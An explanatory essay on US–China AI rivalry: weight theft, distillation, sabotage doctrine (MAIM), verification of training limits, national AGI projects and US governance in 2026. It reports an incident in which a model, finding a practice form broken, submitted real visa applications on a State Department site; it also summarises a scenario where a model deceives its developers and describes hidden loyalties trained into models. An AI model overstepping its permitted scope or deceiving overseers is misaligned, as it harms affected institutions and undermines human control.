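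No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The closest public case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026 for copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies.

Stolen weights also lose value over time. At the recent pace of progress, they would be about 15 points behind the best models on Epoch AI's index after a year. The thief gets only one version, without the methods that produced it or the researchers who could improve it, and needs many chips to run it for a large number of users.

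### Copying through questions

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In the original technique, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. A company's customers usually see only the finished text, so an outsider sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. The student learns the teacher's way of solving those kinds of problems.

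The amount of text can be modest. In February 2026, Anthropic blamed three Chinese companies for 16 million exchanges with Claude: more than 13 million by MiniMax, about 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the text in the earlier pre-training example. That is enough for a good deal of fine-tuning, but the companies would still have needed capable models of their own to start from.

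In April, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. DeepSeek had already responded to a similar charge from OpenAI in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*. It said that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's output when pre-training its base model, but that web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible because such text is common online, but it does not address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has published totals rather than the account records, and it has a commercial interest in tighter controls on its Chinese competitors.

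Distillation works poorly against a secret programme because a rival cannot send questions to a model on a sealed network. Secrecy therefore blocks the cheapest way to copy the model and leaves the rival with espionage. However, if the secret model is adapted from a commercial one, the rival can still distil the commercial version and add secret data of its own.

China has begun to worry about losing its own technology. Gulf News reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data.

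### Racing faster

A government may respond to a rival's secret programme by copying it, speeding up its own, or both, as Stalin did. Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943 with the help of stolen American plans, but the programme was small. Although Stalin knew about the secret American project, he funded a crash programme only after seeing what the weapon did to Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of an all-out effort. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was close to a copy of the American one.

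American officials present speed as defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said in November 2026 that the best protection against foreign AI was for American laboratories to keep a substantial lead. "They are our shield against SI," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). An official in Beijing would see the same lead as a threat, as in a security dilemma.

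Senior Chinese AI figures have also rejected calls to slow down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he supported restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals or exceed their design limits. He and the other speakers were responding to essays by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of them cited a secret American programme.

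A state can also improve its relative position by slowing its rival. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres on 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. Gulf News reports that the restrictions slowed some Chinese models. But Alibaba said it was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. If Chinese developers succeed with domestic chips, Washington will be less able to slow them and will see much less of what they are buying.

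### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it build a superintelligence that could dominate them. They conclude that because each power knows the other would do this, neither should try to build one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

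The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. A state spies on its rival's AI projects to learn how close they are to a dangerous capability.
2. Its agents or hackers secretly interfere with training, for example by corrupting data or damaging chips, so that the model comes out worse.
3. It openly attacks data centres, or the power stations that supply them, by cyberattack.
4. It bombs the data centres.
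5. It threatens wider hostilities if the project continues.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps known in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their work to be confident that no bid for dominance is under way. They also want to keep AI chips and weights away from terrorists, who would not be deterred.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) points out a weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first because of what its rival might soon be able to do.

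An attacker also has to know that a project exists and how far it has got, and a false alarm could start a needless conflict. Suppose that 5 per cent of suspicious sites house an attempt to build superintelligence, and that analysts correctly identify 80 per cent of those but wrongly accuse 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 sites, they would correctly accuse 40 and wrongly accuse 95, so only about 30 per cent of their accusations would be right.

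Adam Khoja and Hendrycks answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a serious project needs huge data centres and many employees, which give spies many ways to learn about it, and that deterrence does not require perfect information. This argument is convincing when applied to a large company whose researchers talk to friends at other companies. A classified programme with vetted staff would leak less, but at the scale needed for a frontier model it would still be difficult to hide.

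Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and no test marks the point of no return. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence work, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would have to draw the line well before the dangerous stage, while they still had time to act. Khoja and Hendrycks suggest treating the full automation of AI research as the main warning sign. They add that nuclear powers have managed with vague red lines for decades and can clarify them by talking. A vague line is riskier here, though, because companies that both governments already encourage are gradually automating research.

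Sabotage between nuclear powers could also escalate to war, and the state being attacked might rush to finish its programme before the next attack. Khoja and Hendrycks reply that the early steps are mild, and that states will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without written rules. In their view, a system of threats that states understand is safer than improvised attacks in a crisis.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes support both sides. The Stuxnet computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, reached Iran's Natanz plant even though it had no internet connection, and damaged about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 without starting a war. Syria did not retaliate militarily after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret weapons programme, as the political scientist Målfrid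 Braut-Hegghammer has shown. None of these countries had nuclear weapons when they were attacked. The closest parallel to the present rivalry may be from 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. The Soviet Union showed no interest in helping, President Johnson decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb in October 1964.

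Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. These were commercial cloud sites, and nobody has suggested that the attackers were trying to stop a training run, but the damage shows how exposed such buildings are.

Wang now runs AI at Meta, whose data centres could become targets under MAIM. In November he published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

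### Limits that each side could check

An agreement to limit training is worth little if either side can break it in secret. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect cheating. Each AI chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a log of every large training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check their fingerprints against the log by repeating small parts of the training.

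Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If an illegal run had left its mark on a fraction f of a country's chips, and they picked k at random:

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of chips were involved in the run, a sample of 60 would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. The formula works only for chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit's plan requires a register that tracks each chip from the factory. The smuggling estimates suggest that this register would have large gaps at first.

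In RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six layers of checks that would be largely independent, so that one failure would not ruin the system. One layer would rely on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The researchers concluded that states could eventually use these layers to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

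In November 2025, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and require states to register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would be illegal. The sixteen chips that the PLA laboratory wanted would be just within the limit for unregistered hardware, and would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Such a treaty could prevent a state from secretly training a frontier model, but armies could still adapt small models.

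Military programmes are particularly hard to inspect. A company can let inspectors into a data centre under a confidentiality agreement, but an intelligence agency that let them in would be showing a rival where it keeps its secrets. A treaty that exempted classified sites would not cover the programmes that rivals fear most.

### Did the US–China dialogue meet again?

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), but there is no public confirmation that it took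 place.

In October, unnamed sources said the United States and China were trying to make AI cooperation an outcome of the Shenzhen summit (The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). Bessent said in a speech before the trip that the two sides would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

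In December The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. The report came out a week before the planned date of the 27th, so it can't show whether officials met that day. They may have met without announcing it.

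The summit produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second promise is narrower, since most military decisions are minor. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. When reporters asked Trump what the minimal safeguards he favoured would involve, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

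Nothing published about the talks covers secret programmes. A Treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for trade lead the talks. The incident channel would depend on each side choosing to report. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum that the two countries still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. In a Caixin article, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Those requirements would also not cover an agency that never releases its models.

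### War games and AI 2027

Researchers have used war games to explore how people might behave in an AI race. These games are exercises in judgement, and their results depend on the rules and the players. In Intelligence Rising, the best documented, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Each round, they divide their resources among research, safety and other aims, and may also negotiate, spy or attack. Facilitators decide what happens, partly by rolling dice, as the technology advances towards AI that could transform the world.

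*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Players usually started racing early. Good outcomes generally required rivals to cooperate, and players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Weak cybersecurity repeatedly changed the course of a game because a leader could lose its advantage to theft.

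These are the facilitators' impressions rather than the results of a controlled experiment. The rules also assume that transformative AI is achievable within the game, so the designers have given players a reason to race. The games are better evidence of moves a government might overlook than of how likely those moves are.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, draws partly on about 25 similar exercises. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. China's leaders respond in mid-2026 by bringing their best researchers together and sending most new chips to a giant protected site beside a nuclear power station. Early in 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to steal the weights of OpenBrain's latest model. American hackers retaliate but do little damage, and officials in both countries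 consider attacks on data centres.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing because China is only months behind, even though OpenBrain's staff have evidence that the newest model is deceiving them. The two countries' AI systems eventually make a deal and kill nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, builds a model it can trust and keeps its lead, but a small committee of officials and executives ends up with enormous power.

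Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose events that seemed plausible to them at each step, but a long chain of plausible events can still be very unlikely as a whole. If each of ten steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, all ten would happen about 11 per cent of the time. There was no public sign by December 2026 that China had centralised its frontier development, although their scenario has this happening by then.

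## Should a state put frontier development into one project?

In a centralised project, one state-directed team would train a country's most capable AI models and hold their weights. American supporters argue that only the state can protect such models from spies and keep them under lawful command. Critics expect a national project to provoke rivals and give a few people dangerous power. Many on both sides think superintelligence could arrive within years, and anyone who doubts that has much less reason to want a project.

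### The case for a national project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and the first recommendation in its 2024 annual report was for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

The commission wanted long contracts and public money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating. The companies would have kept their models, so the plan was closer to a very large subsidy than to the Manhattan Project. The commission offered little evidence that China was running a project of its own.

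Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted much deeper state involvement in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and that AI systems would then take over AI research and might make a decade of progress in a year. He believed officials who saw this coming would not leave it to start-ups, so he expected a government project of some kind by 2027 or 2028. He imagined a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the state, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site.

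Aschenbrenner called this a forecast, but he also gave reasons to welcome it. He doubted that any company could keep Chinese intelligence out, and he trusted an elected government's chain of command more than a chief executive. He also wanted a long lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a dangerous fault, which a lead of two months would not allow. He has since started an investment fund that bets on AI, so he stands to profit from the boom he predicted.

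The consultancy Gladstone AI based its argument mainly on security. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, described weaknesses in American data centres that former special-forces and intelligence officers had pointed out to them. They estimated that one attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion site for six months or more. They wanted any national project to design its sites for security from the start, because protection added to a finished building is slow to install and leaves gaps.

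### Would the winner's lead be decisive?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, published within a few months of the commission's report, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from the supporters' assumptions and reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that every government knows it. A rival about to lose would then have a strong reason to sabotage the project or go to war before it was finished. The leader would hurry to get through this dangerous period, which would make it more likely to lose control of its own system. If the project succeeded anyway, whoever commanded the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners.

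Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the state that is choosing.

| The state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
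| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, the state should hold back when:

4p + (1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p), which gives p > 1/2

In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p is high enough to justify restraint. The two cases differ only in the value of winning alone, which falls from 5 to 3 if a lone winner still risks war or losing control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments should focus on raising p through agreements that each side can check. Their argument is strong against anyone who promises total victory, but it is weaker in practice because the technology for checking such agreements is mostly unfinished, and a government that puts p at 30 per cent would still race.

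Supporters of a single project can also avoid this problem by claiming only that a lead brings large but ordinary military advantages. A rival then has no reason to start a war over it, and a state may still want to be ahead. But it is then hard to see why the country needs an emergency project instead of the companies it already has.

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat now at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, doubt that the lead would be decisive. Their paper, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), describes AGI as a general-purpose technology with thousands of uses and calls the idea of a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. They draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national power depends mostly on how widely a country spreads a technology through its economy. A secret project would be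 poorly suited to spreading AGI in this way.

The record so far favours the doubters. Leads in frontier AI have lasted months, and free models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. But Aschenbrenner's argument is about a period that has not begun, when AI does most AI research, and today's short leads cannot show what would happen then.

### How would China respond?

The physicist Max Tegmark responded to the commission's recommendation by calling an AGI race a "suicide race", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect an open bid for superintelligence to provoke sabotage.

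Chessen and Martell's more practical worry is that the United States could lose. Frontier AI increasingly depends on building data centres and power stations, and China is good at very large construction projects. They cite China's plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and its yearly expansion of power generation, which is five times that of the United States. They concede that export controls give the United States a clear advantage in chips.

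Aschenbrenner hoped that a commanding American lead would eventually persuade China to give up the race in return for shared benefits. That could work if China believed it had no chance of catching up and trusted the terms. Stafford and Trager's model suggests that such deals would work in fewer cases, since a laggard that is close behind prefers to keep racing when the prize is large. With a national project, Chinese officials would also see a government mobilising instead of several companies chasing profits, and they might overestimate the project as badly as American officials once overestimated the German bomb effort.

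### Would one project be faster?

A merger would add little new money. Chessen and Martell put the Manhattan Project's cost at about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about seven times that in 2026.

It could concentrate the chips, however. Suppose that five equally large developers pooled everything for one training run, which would then have five times the computing power. At the recent pace, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the project would jump ahead by:

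ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.59 years, or about 7 months

With three developers, the gain would be about 5 months. In either case the gain comes only once, and the project then advances at the old pace. The real gain would be smaller because the chips are scattered among distant sites and most serve customers. On the other hand, developers would stop running the same experiments five times.

Secrecy could easily cancel all the time gained, since a top secret clearance takes about as long to get. If people had to wait for clearance before they worked with the best model, the project might finish later than the companies would have. A single project would also end the competition that pushes each company to try ideas the others have dismissed. Rose Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which draws heavily on Tom Davidson's ideas, leaves open whether a merger would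 lengthen the lead over China. Pooled resources would help extend the lead, but lost competition and a stronger Chinese response would reduce it.

### Would one project be safer from spies?

A single project would leave fewer targets to guard against theft. If a rival had a 20 per cent chance a year of stealing the weights from each of five companies, and the chances were independent, it would succeed at least once in about 67 per cent of years (1 − 0.8⁵). A merged project would be more secure if its own annual risk were below 67 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the project's advantage, because a thief mainly wants the best model and usually only one or two companies have it.

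A single project would also attract more espionage, because every rival would aim its best spies at the same site, and a successful theft would give them everything at once. The Manhattan Project had its own army security service, but Soviet agents still stole the bomb's design. Hadshar considers the overall effect on security uncertain.

A government could secure frontier development without merging the companies. It could make strict protection a condition of its contracts, lend the companies its counter-intelligence officers and inspect the results. The companies would resist the cost, which competitors abroad would not have to bear. But this approach would address most of Gladstone AI's concerns and keep several developers, so security is a better argument for state help than for a single project.

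### Who would control the result?

The strongest objection to a national project is that it could concentrate power at home. Hadshar gives this more weight than speed or security, and it is the main reason she tentatively thinks centralising would be a mistake. When there are several developers, competitors can expose a company that abuses its model or offer an alternative, and the government is separate from the company. A project that merged the developers with the armed forces would remove much of this protection.

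*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how AI could help a leader or small group seize power. A ruler who seizes power has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and enough of them can refuse. If AI systems did this work, refusal would no longer be an obstacle. A leader could openly order the systems to obey him alone, or a few insiders could train a hidden loyalty into a model that others later trusted with weapons. A small group could also keep the best planning and hacking tools for itself. A centralised project makes all of this easier, because there would be no equally capable AI outside the project to check its model.

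Supporters of state control answer that power is already concentrated. Gibbons compares the heads of frontier companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because each can individually make decisions that could harm millions. She finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful on this point but misleading on others. A released model causes harm later, when other people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent to giving the public a general-purpose tool. She wants American policy to give the government time to deal with the threats, which is nearly the opposite of what the commission used the same analogy to support.

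In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalisation because of the danger of concentrated power, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), rules out rescuing the owners and suggests paying them $20 and bus fare. The American constitution requires fair compensation when the state takes private property, so a real takeover would cost far more. Ackerman also describes AI as becoming embedded in the security state, and a takeover by that state could make this worse.

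Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects public ownership on principle. He argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or jobs, and that AI is only the latest example.

Which danger is greater depends partly on who governs. A company's chief executive cannot arrest anyone and must obey the courts, while a president commands an army but faces elections. According to Common Dreams, President Trump said in September 2026 that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Aschenbrenner's trust in the chain of command assumes that Congress and the courts would restrain whoever is at the top, but they did little of that during the Manhattan Project. Most members of Congress voted to fund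 the project without knowing what the money was for. Harry Truman agreed as a senator to stop asking about it, and he learned the full story only after he became president.

### An Apollo programme, or part-ownership

Chessen and Martell would model a national effort on the Apollo programme, which cost about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project but was public and managed by civilians. Their effort would pay for safety research, new energy supplies and shared data, and for technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also teach people to use AI and help small businesses adopt it, much as agricultural advisers once helped farmers.

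They believe secrecy would destroy public trust, and they cite nuclear power as a warning. They count only 11 deaths from it in the United States in 70 years, yet think its association with weapons held it back for decades.

The Apollo model is less peaceful than Chessen and Martell suggest. President Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the moon, and a Chinese official might not find a public race much more reassuring than a secret one. Chessen and Martell also do not specify who would own the weights of any resulting AGI, which is the hardest question. Their plan would work best alongside private developers and would do little to restrain them.

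A state can also take partial control of a company. Deric Cheng and Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that Washington would probably do this step by step, as new concerns arose. It could put officials on a company's board, require security clearances for key staff, or veto the release of a model. The Trump administration used similar tools on other companies in 2025, taking a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president block decisions such as closing certain plants.

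A golden share in an AI company would let the government veto the company's decisions without having to run a laboratory. But a veto mainly blocks decisions, so it would do little against theft. A president could also use it to remove limits that the company had placed on its model, much as the Pentagon tried to remove Claude's limits by contract. The officials who held the share would need enough expertise to know when to use it.

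Some people in the industry now welcome state involvement, perhaps out of self-interest. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports a claim by Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, that Anthropic and OpenAI want government involvement to shift their legal liabilities and steady their finances. Neither company's leader has called for nationalisation, and Karp's own company earns much of its money from governments. His suspicion still matters, because under a bad deal the public could bear the losses while the owners kept the profits.

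### The voluntary accord

The United States has so far chosen a much lighter arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory duties, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised four layers of control:

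1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. For now there is no common government auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company chooses its own examiner. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but those auditors follow legal standards and answer to a regulator.

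The accord binds companies that train frontier models. Nothing in it covers a model that an agency trains or adapts for itself.

An earlier measure shows how competition has limited the arrangement. A draft of the June 2026 order on voluntary government testing gave officials 90 days with a new model. The signed version gives them 30, after objections from the industry and from Trump's former adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had called off a signing event in May, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

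### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Emil Michael of the Pentagon and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. It will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so it is not the start of a centralised development project. Its charter includes finding ways to respond to incidents under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

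Its first case came within days. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

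On 9 October the force told AI companies that they must disclose such incidents at once and repair any harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It called this a national security obligation, but according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the statement named no penalty. A company that stayed silent would still risk official anger and perhaps its contracts.

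The Super Intelligence Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October 2026 and adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to recommend what part the federal government should play in AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models, but discussed no new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies, including the NSA, published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training.

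Michael is responsible for designing the reporting system. He knows the companies well, which helps, but he is also a senior official at one of their largest potential customers, and he took the Pentagon's side in its long dispute with Anthropic. A company may hesitate to describe its model's faults to the person who decides whether to buy the model.

Other work has followed slowly. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate cases involving AI and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December members of the force met the companies to set dates for the accord, which are listed in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside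 auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each board committee should aim to hold its first review by then.

Congress may replace some of this with law. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and to mandate audits when a company uses AI to build its next models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. A business group wants to go further and let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies disclose how AI helps to develop their models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such disclosures would give officials some warning if the rapid progress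 that Aschenbrenner predicted had begun.

### Safeguards for a project, if a state creates one

Several critics have proposed safeguards in case a government centralises anyway. The most basic is a law that defines the project's purpose, leadership and end date. The Manhattan Project got its permanent legal framework only after the war, when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the work from the army to a civilian commission and created a joint committee to oversee it. If Congress or another legislature waited as long with an AI project, the project might finish its most powerful model before the law passed.

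Davidson and his colleagues concentrate on the models. They want developers to train models to obey the law instead of any one person, and to refuse to help anyone seize power, whatever their rank. The project would publish these rules, and outside teams would search the weights and training data for hidden loyalties. Because such searches are still unreliable, the project should also keep tamper-proof records of who changed a model and how, so that a small group cannot secretly alter it.

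They also recommend sharing access. If Congress, the courts and inspectors general could use systems as capable as the president's, they could search the project's records and test official claims about it. Sharing access removes some of the project's secrecy, and each extra user could leak information, so this safeguard against a coup partly weakens the safeguard against spies.

A project could split control as well. Suppose five officials each held part of the key to the weights, any three had to agree before anyone could use them in a new way, and each official had a 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse. If they decided independently, three or more would agree less than 1 per cent of the time. If one president had appointed all five and could dismiss them, they would hardly be deciding independently, and the risk could be close to 10 per cent. The key-holders would therefore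 have to come from institutions that do not answer to the same person.

Some proposals bring in other countries for the same reason. MacAskill and Hadshar of Forethought suggest learning from Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American share of the votes started at about 61 per cent and fell as more countries joined. Allies with a real share in an AI project could object to its misuse, and would have less reason to start their own. But Intelsat's members shared a telephone service, and a government that believed its model could decide a war would be far less willing to give away votes.
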